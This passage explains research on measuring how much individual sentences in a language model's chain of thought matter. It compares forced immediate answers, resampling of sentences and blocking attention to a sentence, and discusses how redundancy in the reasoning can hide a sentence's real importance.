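An earlier kind of test interrupts the reasoning after each sentence and forces the model to answer immediately. It misses the importance of the thirteenth sentence because the model hasn't done the conversion at that point. Across all the problems, forced answers made calculations look most important. With resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more, since they determine which calculations follow.

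Bogdan and colleagues also tested a method closer to a removal score. They kept the reasoning fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The results agreed only weakly with resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effect on a later one, while resampling also includes indirect effects through the sentences in between. Blocking attention may also put the model in conditions unlike those it was trained on, as the researchers acknowledge.

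Resampling avoids unnatural gaps because the model writes every replacement, but redundancy is still a problem. If a replacement sentence omits the decimal conversion but the model produces it three sentences later, most continuations will still reach 19. The original sentence will then look unimportant, even though the model actually used it to reach its answer.
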